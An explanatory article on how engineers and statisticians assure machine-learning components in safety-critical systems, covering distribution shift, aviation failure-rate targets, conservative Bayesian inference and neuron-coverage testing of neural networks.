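# Engineering and statistical treatment of machine-learning systems in safety-critical use

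## Two ways to judge a learned model

Machine learning is a family of methods for building software from data. To find pedestrians in camera images, for example, a computer adjusts a very flexible formula until its answers match the labels on a large set of pictures, so nobody has to write down what a pedestrian looks like. The adjusted formula is the learned model. Such models are now used in medical imaging, self-driving cars, avionics and other safety-critical systems, whose failure can hurt people or seriously damage property or the environment. Assurance means both justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use and the work that produces that confidence.

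There are two established ways to judge a learned model. Under the engineering treatment, people judge it as a built product. They set requirements, trace the design back to them, test, and repair defects. Under the statistical treatment, they judge it as an estimator, measuring its error rate on a sample and reporting that rate with its uncertainty. The two treatments can lead to different verdicts on the same model, and they fail differently when real-world inputs change. With either one, it is useful to ask what people checked, what they assumed about future inputs, and what happened once those inputs changed.

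The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), written by a committee of American researchers, describes machine learning and safety engineering as communities that have different methods, standards and cultures, and minimal contact with each other.

### Examples in place of a specification

In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with the right answer, such as "pedestrian". The model has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answers are on the examples, including missed objects, misnamed objects and errors in position. The training algorithm changes the parameters a little at a time to lower the loss, until the loss stops falling. The loss rarely reaches zero, and even a model with zero loss on its training pictures may make mistakes on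 new ones.

Engineers can trace a line of ordinary code, such as "if the obstacle is closer than ten metres, brake", to a sentence in a requirements document, but they cannot do this for any parameter in a neural network. The designers convey what they want through the examples they choose, which is why Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson write in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) that the data "encode the requirements".

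If nobody photographed pedestrians under umbrellas, the specification does not cover them, and no document shows the gap. The National Academies committee says such gaps are also hard to find by searching the data, because camera images contain so many pixels that every image lies far from every other, and because many projects reuse data collected for another purpose.

A team can still write requirements for where its data come from, how fresh they must be, and how accurate the finished model must be. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) expresses the accuracy targets as thresholds instead of yes-or-no conditions. Such a threshold is partly a statistical statement, and it is incomplete until someone specifies which inputs the accuracy refers to.

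### The engineering treatment

Safety engineers begin with a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways a system could hurt someone and estimate how often each might happen and how bad it would be. Frequency and severity together make up the risk. A system counts as safe when its risk is below a tolerable level, which differs between, say, a commercial flight and a military one. If the risk is too high, engineers change the design, perhaps by adding a second kind of sensor.

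The analysis produces requirements that become more detailed at each lower level of the system. "The car must not hit a pedestrian" becomes "the car must brake in time for a pedestrian in its lane", which becomes "the camera software must find any pedestrian within fifty metres in a fifth of a second". The V-model is the usual diagram of this process. Requirements and design run down the left arm of the V, from the whole system to the single module, and tests run up the right arm in the reverse order. *Testing Software Systems* (2022) explains that each development step on the left has a matching check on the right.

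The V-model depends on traceability, the ability to link every part of an implementation to a requirement and every requirement to a test. When a test fails, an engineer can follow the links back to the code at fault and the reason that code exists. Engineers can also spot code that no requirement explains and requirements that no test covers. Car suppliers still work this way, but faster than before. In S&P Global's *The V-Model, recompiled*, the supplier Aptiv describes automated pipelines that run requirements-linked tests before any new code is added to the product. Aptiv interprets ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, as requiring rigour and traceability but not a particular pace of development.

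Tests cover only a tiny part of the conditions a system may meet, so engineers use them mainly to check the development process. If the hazard analysis, design and reviews were sound, the tests should find few faults. A run of failures suggests a problem in that earlier work, which fixing the failed cases one by one will not correct. Outsiders often misunderstand this role. James (2026) reports in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* that Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of autonomous vehicles, complained in June 2026 of "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety".

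The evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated operational domain. This domain is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as road types, weather or patient groups. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that the guarantees no longer hold outside this domain, and that in a complicated environment it is hard to tell when a system has left it.

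All of this depends on the requirement being right. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retells a case that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson described forty years ago. A computer controlling a chemical reactor had to leave all controlled variables unchanged after any fault. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add catalyst. The system engineers had used "controlled variables" to mean things like temperature and pressure, but the programmers took it to mean the valve setting, and the reactor overheated. Even perfect traceability from the requirement to its code and test would not have prevented this.

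People can still write down what a learned component such as a pedestrian detector should achieve, but below that level of the V they have a data set and a training run, with no chain of smaller requirements to trace. The National Academies committee concludes that the many established software safeguards generally do not fit a technology that is "not specification driven".

### The statistical treatment

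A statistician asks how often the model is wrong across a population, meaning all the cases the answer should cover. Nobody can examine the whole population, so the statistician takes a sample. In machine learning, the standard procedure is the held-out test, in which developers set aside part of their data, train the model on the rest, and count its errors on the part they set aside.

*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes a project from the mid-1970s in which the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know whether compounds contained chlorine without paying a chemist to study each one. The agency had measurements on 30,000 compounds of known structure, which the project divided at random into 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. The resulting decision tree, a long series of yes-or-no questions, was right 95 percent of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and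 for those without.

A confidence interval expresses how far chance could have moved such a figure. If a model errs on a fraction *e* of *n* test cases, the usual 95 percent interval is

*e* ± 1.96 × √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*).

For an error rate of 5 percent measured on 5,000 compounds, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4.4 to 5.6 percent. Intervals made this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100.

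They do so only if the test cases are independent draws from the same distribution as future cases. Breiman himself names independent draws from one unknown distribution as the theory's only assumption. A random split makes the training and test compounds alike, but it does not ensure that next year's compounds will resemble them. Another of his projects, a forecast of ozone levels in Los Angeles, used the first five years of records for training and the last two for testing. This is a harder test because it includes whatever changed between the two periods. The project failed, with too many false alarms, though the crude methods of the time may be enough to explain the failure.

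The statistical treatment is attractive because it works on a black box. Evaluators can count a model's mistakes without having foreseen them or knowing how the model reaches its answers.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data seen in use, either in the input X or in the relation between X and the correct answer Y. It is important to distinguish three kinds, because a remedy for one may not help with another.

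- A changed mix of known inputs. The distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while P(Y | X), the chance of each answer given the input, stays put. The technical name is covariate shift. More rain than usual will do it.
- A changed relation between input and outcome, or concept shift. P(Y | X) itself changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a revised treatment protocol, after which patients with the same features have different outcomes. Watching the inputs alone will not reveal this, since they may look exactly as before.
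- Novelty, an input of a kind that the training data did not contain.

Many authors treat novelty as a case of one of the other two. Hodge and colleagues, for instance, list a vision model that learned from daytime images and then works at night as a covariate shift. This is a changed mix if the training set included some night images, but novelty if it included none. There is a mathematical reason to keep novelty separate. If the training distribution gives an input zero probability, it does not define P(Y | X) for that input, so there is nothing to compare the new relation with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of concept shift becomes ill-defined in this situation. In practice, flawless behaviour on familiar inputs need not constrain what a model does on unfamiliar ones, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also points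 out.

Novelty is also different from leaving the operational domain, because engineers define the domain in writing, while the training data covers only what happened to be collected. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, but a rare European sign is inside it, even if the training set contains few or no pictures of that sign.

In practice, the different kinds of shift occur together, and *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* calls such joint shifts "more common than not" in medicine. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, describe a model that diagnosed pneumonia well on chest X-rays from the hospital that supplied its training data, and significantly worse on those from two other hospital networks. The held-out test had been carried out properly, but on a different population from the patients at those networks.

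### One model, two error rates

An example with invented numbers shows how much a change in the mix of scenarios can matter. A scenario is a described class of situations within the operational domain, and the operational profile records how often each scenario occurs in real use. Suppose a pedestrian detector encounters three scenarios. Its developers test it on 10,000 pictures in the proportions of an ordinary summer, but the proportions change in winter.

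| Scenario | Error rate | Summer share | Errors per 10,000 | Winter share | Errors per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.1% | 90% | 9 | 70% | 7 |
| Rain | 1% | 9% | 9 | 20% | 20 |
| Night | 20% | 1% | 20 | 10% | 200 |
| All | | 100% | 38 | 100% | 227 |

The overall error rate is the sum of each share times its error rate. This is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.38 percent in summer and 0.07 + 0.20 + 2.00 = 2.27 percent in winter, about a sixfold increase with the same model.

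The confidence interval for 38 errors in 10,000 runs from about 0.26 to 0.50 percent, which is correct for summer but did not indicate the rise in winter. A statistician who knew the winter shares could have predicted the rise by reweighting the three error rates, but only roughly. The night error rate is based on 100 pictures, so its interval runs from about 12 to 28 percent, and this uncertainty alone puts the winter total anywhere between 1.5 and 3 percent.

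Reweighting does not help with the other kinds of shift. Suppose the authorities decide that riders of electric scooters now count as pedestrians. The pictures stay the same, but some of the right answers change. If this raises the clear-day error rate to 2 percent, the summer total becomes 2.09 percent, even though the share of pictures from each condition has not changed. Or suppose 2 percent of the pictures show snow, which the developers never tested. The total could then be anywhere from 0.37 to 2.37 percent, depending on the error rate in snow.

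An engineer who required at most 1 percent error in every scenario would have rejected the detector on the day of the test, because it exceeds that limit at night, whatever the share of night driving. The team could then collect more night pictures and retrain, or take night out of the operational domain. With night excluded, the error rate is 0.18 percent in summer and 0.30 percent in winter, so the change of season hardly matters. But this protection covers only the scenarios on the engineer's list, which did not include snow. The verdict on each scenario is also uncertain, because it rests on an error rate estimated from a hundred pictures.

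### An old dispute and its present form

Statisticians raised the problem of changed conditions long before cars used learned models. In a 2001 article, Breiman urged his profession to judge models by their predictive accuracy on test sets. The British statistician David Cox replied in the same issue. He accepted that a black box may be the better choice for predictions about situations much like those in the data, but said that predictions often concern quite different conditions. His examples were how the British epidemic of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, would develop and what would happen to American cancer rates if doctors cut their use of X-rays by a tenth. He thought prediction in such cases became "more and more tentative" without some understanding of the underlying process. He also warned that confidence intervals describe idealised conditions and are therefore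 "often lower bounds to real uncertainty".

Breiman quoted the passage on changed conditions and wrote "I agree." He and Cox disagreed about other cases, where Breiman objected that Cox left almost no room for black-box methods. The best-known advocate of the test set therefore acknowledged its main limit at the outset, but many who adopted the practice ignored that limit. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, complain that researchers now often rely on held-out tests even when the data do not come from the population of interest. They want developers to state which future populations they consider possible and to assess a prediction method across all of them, for example by how far it could fall short of the best available choice in the worst case. This statistical approach addresses shift directly, but Dominitz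 and Manski admit that the computations are often demanding. Someone also has to list the possible populations, much as an engineer lists scenarios.

The software engineer Mary Shaw, of Carnegie Mellon, made this issue the focus of a keynote address in July 2026. She argued that generative AI has a foundation that is "statistical rather than formal", which limits any assurance about its output to statements of probability. She cited Koopman's view that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic and not rigorous. However, a pedestrian detector with fixed parameters will normally give the same answer to the same picture. Chance enters through the training examples and the pictures the detector receives on the street. The V-model breaks because requirements are missing below the top level.

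Shaw does not treat conventional software as the ideal. She cites the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a flawed data file crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The company had validated the security code running on them in February, but had not tested it with that file. She proposes giving up the all-or-nothing notion of correctness and recording, for each property that matters, a value, how credible that value is, and where it came from. One record could then include a proof, a benchmark result and an expert's judgement. She leaves open how to choose among the available techniques.

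Practitioners already make a similar distinction. In March and April 2026, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed eighteen senior people in fields from telecoms and defence to banking for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026). All of them either used generative AI to write software or built it into their systems. Their accounts of how they come to trust such a system fell into four groups. Two correspond fairly closely to the engineering and statistical treatments. The other two are operational trust, which comes from watching results in use, and containment-based trust, which comes from isolating the model so that it can do little harm.

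Engineering trust rests on staged validation, risk analysis and checkpoints. A consultant on underwater vehicles described a customer who wanted one-button operation, which he broke into about 250 parts, taking each one seriously. On one project, engineers extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. The five-million-dollar vehicle, still in a test environment, strayed off course after its third obstacle and tripped its emergency stop. The consultant blamed the skipped tests, not the autonomy. An architect of defence surveillance systems gave the clearest account of statistical trust, saying that success is "no longer digital, on or off". He would accept output that varied within a margin of error, and would watch the running system for drift. This goes further than a held-out test because measurement continues after release.

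Eighteen interviews cannot show how common each attitude is or which leads to safer systems, and Bosch and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The interviews do show people mixing the two attitudes. An architect of driver-assistance software, who works towards a target of one failure per hundred million hours, plans to gather evidence over four or five successive releases because no single round of verification will be enough. He also thinks his field does not yet have the methods to support a real assurance case. The defence architect's customers accept that success will be a matter of degree, but still "struggle to define" what degree they would accept.

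## Flight software and the limits of failure-rate testing

Aviation regulators had to choose between engineering and statistical treatment long before anyone proposed putting learned models in aircraft. When computers took over flight controls, regulators already had a numerical target for the rate of dangerous failures. That rate was too low to measure before an aircraft entered service, so regulators judge flight software mainly by how its developers built and checked it.

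### The one-in-a-billion target

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains the target in a guidance circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The average probability of such a condition must be on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, and no single failure may cause it.

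The figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that about a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. This left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

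These are rough guesses, but the resulting requirement is not absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying, and that each aircraft carries many critical systems.

The FAA handles mistakes in requirements, design and code separately from broken parts. Exhaustive testing can find such mistakes only in simple systems, because complex ones have too many states to test. In the circular, the FAA therefore accepts development assurance for complex systems, meaning planned work to find and correct errors, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

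### The zero-failure rule

Software does not wear out. A faulty program gives the same wrong answer whenever the same input meets the same internal state. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain why it still makes sense to speak of a failure rate: the outside world supplies the inputs, and nobody knows when one that triggers a fault will arrive. If the chance of such an input stays constant, the program fails at a constant rate *r* per hour, and the probability of *T* hours without a failure is

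P(no failure in *T* hours) = e^(−*rT*).

Now suppose that a test of *T* hours ends without a failure. If the true rate were *r* or higher, a clean test would have had a probability of at most e^(−*rT*). To claim with confidence 1 − *a* that the rate is below *r*, the tester needs this probability to be no more than *a*:

e^(−*rT*) ≤ *a*, and therefore *T* ≥ ln(1/*a*)/*r*.

For *r* = 10⁻⁹ and *a* = 0.05, ln(20) is about 3, so the test must last about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need 340 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, that lists the same 3 billion hours for the standard's highest safety level.

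Under the rule, modest targets require much less testing. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines that did not allow anyone to assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. About 30,000 demands without a failure would support a claim that the rate is no higher than that at 95 percent confidence, which is a feasible test. The same arithmetic determines how many miles a driverless car must cover to demonstrate its safety.

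### Attempts to shorten the test

One idea is to run the program faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that this can work for a system that receives very few inputs. If a system receives one input a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, checking a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission would take 1.3 years. For a flight-control program, which receives ten or more inputs a second, the same check would take over a million years.

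Computers have become much faster since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that very long simulated tests are now feasible, but they say that other doubts then matter more. These include whether the simulator is faithful and whether the test oracle, the means of deciding if an answer is right, can be trusted. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) give an example in *Assurance 2.0* of an oracle that engineers validated on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since, that validation may be worthless as evidence about the new version.

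Another idea is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

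Frequent faults show up early, and rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious assessor has to restart the count of failure-free hours after each repair.

### Why redundant versions do not rescue the measurement

Aircraft designers achieve very low failure rates in hardware by duplicating parts. The software equivalent is to have three teams write the same program independently and use a voter to select the majority answer. The system then fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input.

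Suppose each of three versions fails with probability *p* = 10⁻⁶ per run, which a tester could establish in about five weeks at one run per second. If the versions fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is about 3*p*², or 3 × 10⁻¹² per run. Five weeks of testing would then seem to establish a failure rate of roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the same system's hourly failure probability could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. The system fails at least as often as any two versions fail together, so the rate of joint failures must be below the target, and measuring that rate takes as long as testing a single program would have.

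A long test can even be misleading. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 percent of the inputs, but multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

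Part of the explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, that each version fails on a random tenth of those, and that no version fails on the rest. Each version's overall failure rate is then 1 in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on one in 10,000, even if the teams had no contact with each other.

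Redundant versions can still be worth having. Daniels and Tudor report that Les Hatton later analyzed the Knight and Leveson data and found that a three-version system was on average five to nine times more reliable than a single version. This gain is far short of what the aviation target requires.

### The test inputs must follow the operational profile

The zero-failure rule applies to future use only if the test inputs occur in the same proportions as in the operational profile. Three billion failure-free hours of cruising in calm air would be little evidence that the software can handle landing in a crosswind. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and use the results to calculate its reliability in another.

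Daniels and Tudor object to assuming a constant failure rate. They describe a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. They also cite the European rocket Ariane 5, which reused software from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so a number grew too large for the space the code gave it, and the rocket was lost less than a minute into its first flight in 1996. The software had worked on Ariane 4, but under a different operational profile.

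Daniels and Tudor conclude that many software reliability models do not deserve confidence. Their examples show that a failure-free record can be weaker evidence than the rule implies, but the claim that a good development process achieves a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ needs separate evidence.

### What the development process shows

For flight software, the main guidance on process is DO-178C, which industry and regulators wrote together. It assigns each program a level according to the worst failure the program could cause, from A for catastrophic down to E for no effect on safety. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, counts the objectives in the previous version, DO-178B: 66 at Level A, 65 at B, 57 at C and 28 at D. The objectives include reviews, tests, plans and traceability from requirements to code and tests. People other than the developers must do some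 of the checks.

Developers write their tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. This measure is called structural coverage. Level A software requires a strict form, modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the line "if the aircraft is below 50 feet and the wheels are down", three cases are enough: both conditions true, only the height condition false, and only the wheel condition false.

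According to Rushby, this does more than make testing thorough. Tests written from the requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are almost as detailed as the code. Code that no such test can reach may be a function nobody asked for.

All of this is evidence that the program matches its requirements, but it doesn't measure how often the program will fail. DO-178C states that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". The number of objectives at each level also has no obvious relation to the target failure rate. Levels A and B differed by one objective in DO-178B, while the failure rates that regulators tolerate for the corresponding hazards differ by a factor of 100. Rushby calls it a conundrum that more evidence of correctness should justify claiming that failures will be rarer.

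The record is nevertheless very good. When Rushby wrote, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. He credits this partly to the guidance and partly to careful accident investigation, experienced companies and slow change in aircraft design. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, so checking the code against those requirements could not have revealed the danger.

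Littlewood and Strigini argued that regulators had demanded a very low failure probability, found that nobody could demonstrate it, and adopted another method that was also insufficient. They showed that a process's past success proves little about its next product. If all *n* earlier products met their target, and the assessor had no prior opinion of the process, the probability that the next product will meet its target is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90 percent. Even this figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that the assessor knows the old ones met their target.

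### Conservative Bayesian inference

Some engineers have since cited these arguments in defence of DO-178B, reasoning that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ anyway. Littlewood and Strigini rejected this defence in 2011. They argued that reviews and coverage tests aim to remove every fault, so they are evidence for the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it has no faults and will never fail, but not direct evidence for any particular failure rate above zero.

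Conservative Bayesian inference combines this probability with a record of failure-free operation. The assessor begins with a prior confidence *θ*, based on the process evidence, that the program is perfect. With probability 1 − *θ* it is imperfect and fails at some unknown rate *r*. The method is conservative because the assessor uses whichever value of *r* gives the worst prediction.

Suppose *θ* is 0.9 and the program has run for *T* = 1 million hours without failing. Write *x* for e^(−*rT*), the chance that an imperfect program would have survived this long. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a failure in the next million hours is

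0.1 × *x*(1 − *x*) / (0.9 + 0.1*x*).

If *r* is high, *x* is close to 0, and the program would almost certainly have failed already. If *r* is very low, *x* is close to 1, and the program will probably survive the next million hours too. The worst case is in between, at *x* ≈ 0.49 (about 0.7 failures per million hours), where the formula gives 2.6 percent.

The prior confidence alone would have allowed a 10 percent chance of failure, and the clean record alone would justify even less confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated in 1993 that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run for *T* hours without failure can give it only even odds of surviving another *T* hours.

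The results for three levels of prior confidence are as follows.

| Prior confidence that the program is perfect | Worst-case chance of failure in the next *T* hours, after *T* clean ones | Clean hours needed for a worst-case chance of 10⁻⁹ in the next hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 280 million |
| 90% | 2.6% | 39 million |
| 99% | 0.25% | 3.7 million |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would collect 39 million hours in 13 years. So when the aircraft enters service, confidence in the software has to rest mostly on the process evidence, and operation gradually adds to it. The last column is also a weaker claim than the zero-failure rule, because it averages over the possibility that the program is perfect. An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that the program is perfect would still need about 750 million hours to reach 95 percent confidence that the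 rate is below 10⁻⁹.

The method has two weak points. Somebody must justify the 90 percent figure, and it is hard to find eight flawless predecessors and even harder to verify that they were flawless. Like the zero-failure rule, the method also assumes that the operational profile stays the same.

### What changes when the component is learned

The zero-failure rule applies regardless of how a program works internally, so a neural network would need the same 3 billion hours as hand-written code. But the process evidence that could make up for missing hours is much weaker for a neural network.

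The code that runs a neural network is mostly loops that multiply and add. Engineers can trace that code to requirements and test every branch of it, but they cannot do the same for the parameters. A few inputs may exercise all the code and reveal almost nothing about what the network has learned. Aviation's new draft standards for learned components have to fill this gap.

The assessor also cannot rely on confidence in perfection, because nobody expects a pedestrian detector to be perfect, and a single mistake in a held-out test proves that it is not. Then *θ* = 0, and the calculation above gives no useful guarantee, however long the system runs without failure. The assessor needs a different prior, such as confidence that the error rate is below some small value, and evidence to support it.

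*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes one source of such evidence, an estimate of the probability that a classifier mislabels a randomly chosen input in use. The method combines the operational profile with checks of how often small changes to an input alter the answer. The researchers tested it on cases including simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. The estimate depends on knowing the operational profile, which is difficult for camera images.

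Retraining makes it harder to build up a failure-free record. After a small repair to ordinary code, an engineer can sometimes argue from the design that the rest of the program behaves as before. Retraining can change every parameter, so there is little basis for counting the old model's hours toward the new model's record.

It is more practical to design the system so that no complex program has to be ultra-reliable, as Littlewood and Strigini recommended for software in general. A simple conventional monitor could check a learned component and override it. If the component fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 10,000, dangerous failures should occur about once in 100 million hours. This holds only if engineers measured the monitor's miss rate on inputs that make the learned component fail. If they measured it on ordinary inputs, they have again assumed that the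 two fail independently, when fog that causes the component to fail may also cause the monitor to miss the failure.

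## Coverage tests and proofs applied to neural networks

Engineers can check conventional software by measuring how much of the program their tests exercise, and sometimes by proving that a requirement holds for every input in some region. In 2017, researchers adapted both methods to neural networks. The coverage measure is a poor guide to finding faults. Proofs work on a small collision-avoidance system for aircraft because engineers can state its requirements as inequalities between numbers, but nobody knows how to state the requirements for a pedestrian detector that way.

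### Neuron coverage

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of code in each of their networks. In place of code coverage, they proposed neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. For a set of test inputs *T* and a threshold *t*,

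NC(*T*) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds *t* for at least one input in *T*) / (total number of neurons).

If a photograph pushes the outputs of five of a network's eight neurons above the threshold, coverage is 62.5 percent. A second photograph increases coverage only if it activates at least one of the other three. With outputs scaled from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 0.75, the ten inputs that ran all the code covered at most a third of the neurons in any network tested. In three large image classifiers, they covered between 0.3 and 1.5 percent.

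Coverage testing is applied to neural networks because their learned rules, like a program's branches, may contain mistakes that stay hidden until an input triggers them. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, and goes wrong only when its "nose" and "red" neurons are both active. Ordinary test photographs would rarely reveal this mistake, because few of them show a red nose like a clown's.

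### The search for disagreement

A tool that generates new test inputs also needs a way to check whether the network's answer is right. DeepXplore compares several networks trained for the same task and treats any disagreement as a sign that at least one is wrong.

The search starts from a seed, such as a road photograph, to which all the networks give the same answer *c*. The program picks one network at random and then changes the photograph to increase the quantity

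(the other networks' total confidence in *c*) − *λ*₁ × (the chosen network's confidence in *c*) + *λ*₂ × (the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated).

The first two terms make the chosen network's output differ from the others', and the third raises coverage. The constants *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the terms' relative weights. The program calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the total, adjusts the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the parameters instead of the pixels. To keep the pictures plausible, extra rules limit the changes, for example to brightening or darkening the whole image or adding small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens.

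Pei and colleagues tried this on fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks: reading handwritten digits, naming objects in photographs, steering a car, and detecting malicious PDF files and Android apps. From 2,000 seeds, they found 789 to 2,000 disagreements for each network, and the search took about a second per input on a laptop. One steering network correctly turned left on a road photograph but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

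These counts can't be read as error rates, because the search deliberately looks for disagreements and nobody measured how often the resulting lighting occurs on real roads. In the steering task, it found disagreements for most of the seeds, although all three networks had predicted the steering angle very accurately on ordinary test images. The method also misses any mistake that all the networks make. The three steering networks learned from the same data, so there is even less reason to expect them to fail independently than there is for flight programs written by separate teams.

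Adding a coverage term did not help the search find more disagreements. Pei and colleagues ran the digit search three times with the term and three times without it. The term raised coverage by only a little over one percentage point, and each time the search found fewer disagreements with the term than without it, for instance 776 instead of 871. The resulting pictures differed more from their seeds, however, which Pei and colleagues count as a gain because many disagreements may have the same cause.

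High coverage was also easy to reach, even with testing that few engineers would consider adequate for a steering system. Starting from twelve road images, the search activated every neuron outside the fully connected layers of a steering network in about ten seconds.

### Whether coverage predicts fault-finding

Other researchers soon proposed finer measures. One divides each neuron's output range into many sections and counts how many the tests reach. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, adapts the strict coverage measure that aviation requires for its most critical software.

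Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that coverage tools probably found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, rather than because they achieved high coverage. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to fool a network. In a preliminary study, Li and colleagues found such examples throughout the many small regions that the finer coverage measures define, whereas natural inputs were very sparse there.

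Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard programs for making adversarial examples and added a term that rewards spreading activity across more neurons. They varied the weight of this term and other settings to produce 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, for eight networks that read digits, classify small photographs or steer cars. For each suite, they measured neuron coverage at four thresholds and the share of images the network got wrong, which they treated as the defect detection rate.

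Eight networks, four thresholds and two attack programs make 64 possible correlations between coverage and defect detection. Only two were strongly positive (at least 0.7), and 33 were negative. The average share of successful attacks fell from 65 percent without the coverage term to 35 percent at its highest weight. Part of that fall may come from the set-up, because increasing the weight on coverage leaves less of the search effort for fooling the network. But anyone who uses coverage as a target faces the same trade-off.

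The digit experiments revealed a flaw in the measure, which is that images of the digit 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits. When Harel-Canada and colleagues altered 300 images, 30 of each digit, to raise coverage by about 40 percent, the network labelled 45 percent of them as an 8. The researchers also found, among pictures produced by DeepXplore and a similar tool, many road scenes that had turned completely white but still carried the original steering angle as the correct answer.

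Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. The unaltered images covered an average of 86 percent of neurons across the eight networks at a threshold of 0, but only 1.2 percent at 0.75. A requirement such as 90 percent coverage therefore means little until someone justifies the threshold.

Neural Coverage (NLC), a 2023 criterion, avoids thresholds by measuring how widely neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object that the score can fall when testers add tests. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of the outputs. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a score of 100, but adding two more with +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers address this by ignoring any test that does not raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In this example,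 it is 100 if the large values come first and 62.5 if the small ones do. In experiments on real networks, order alone lowered the score by up to 10 percent. NLC also has no maximum, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

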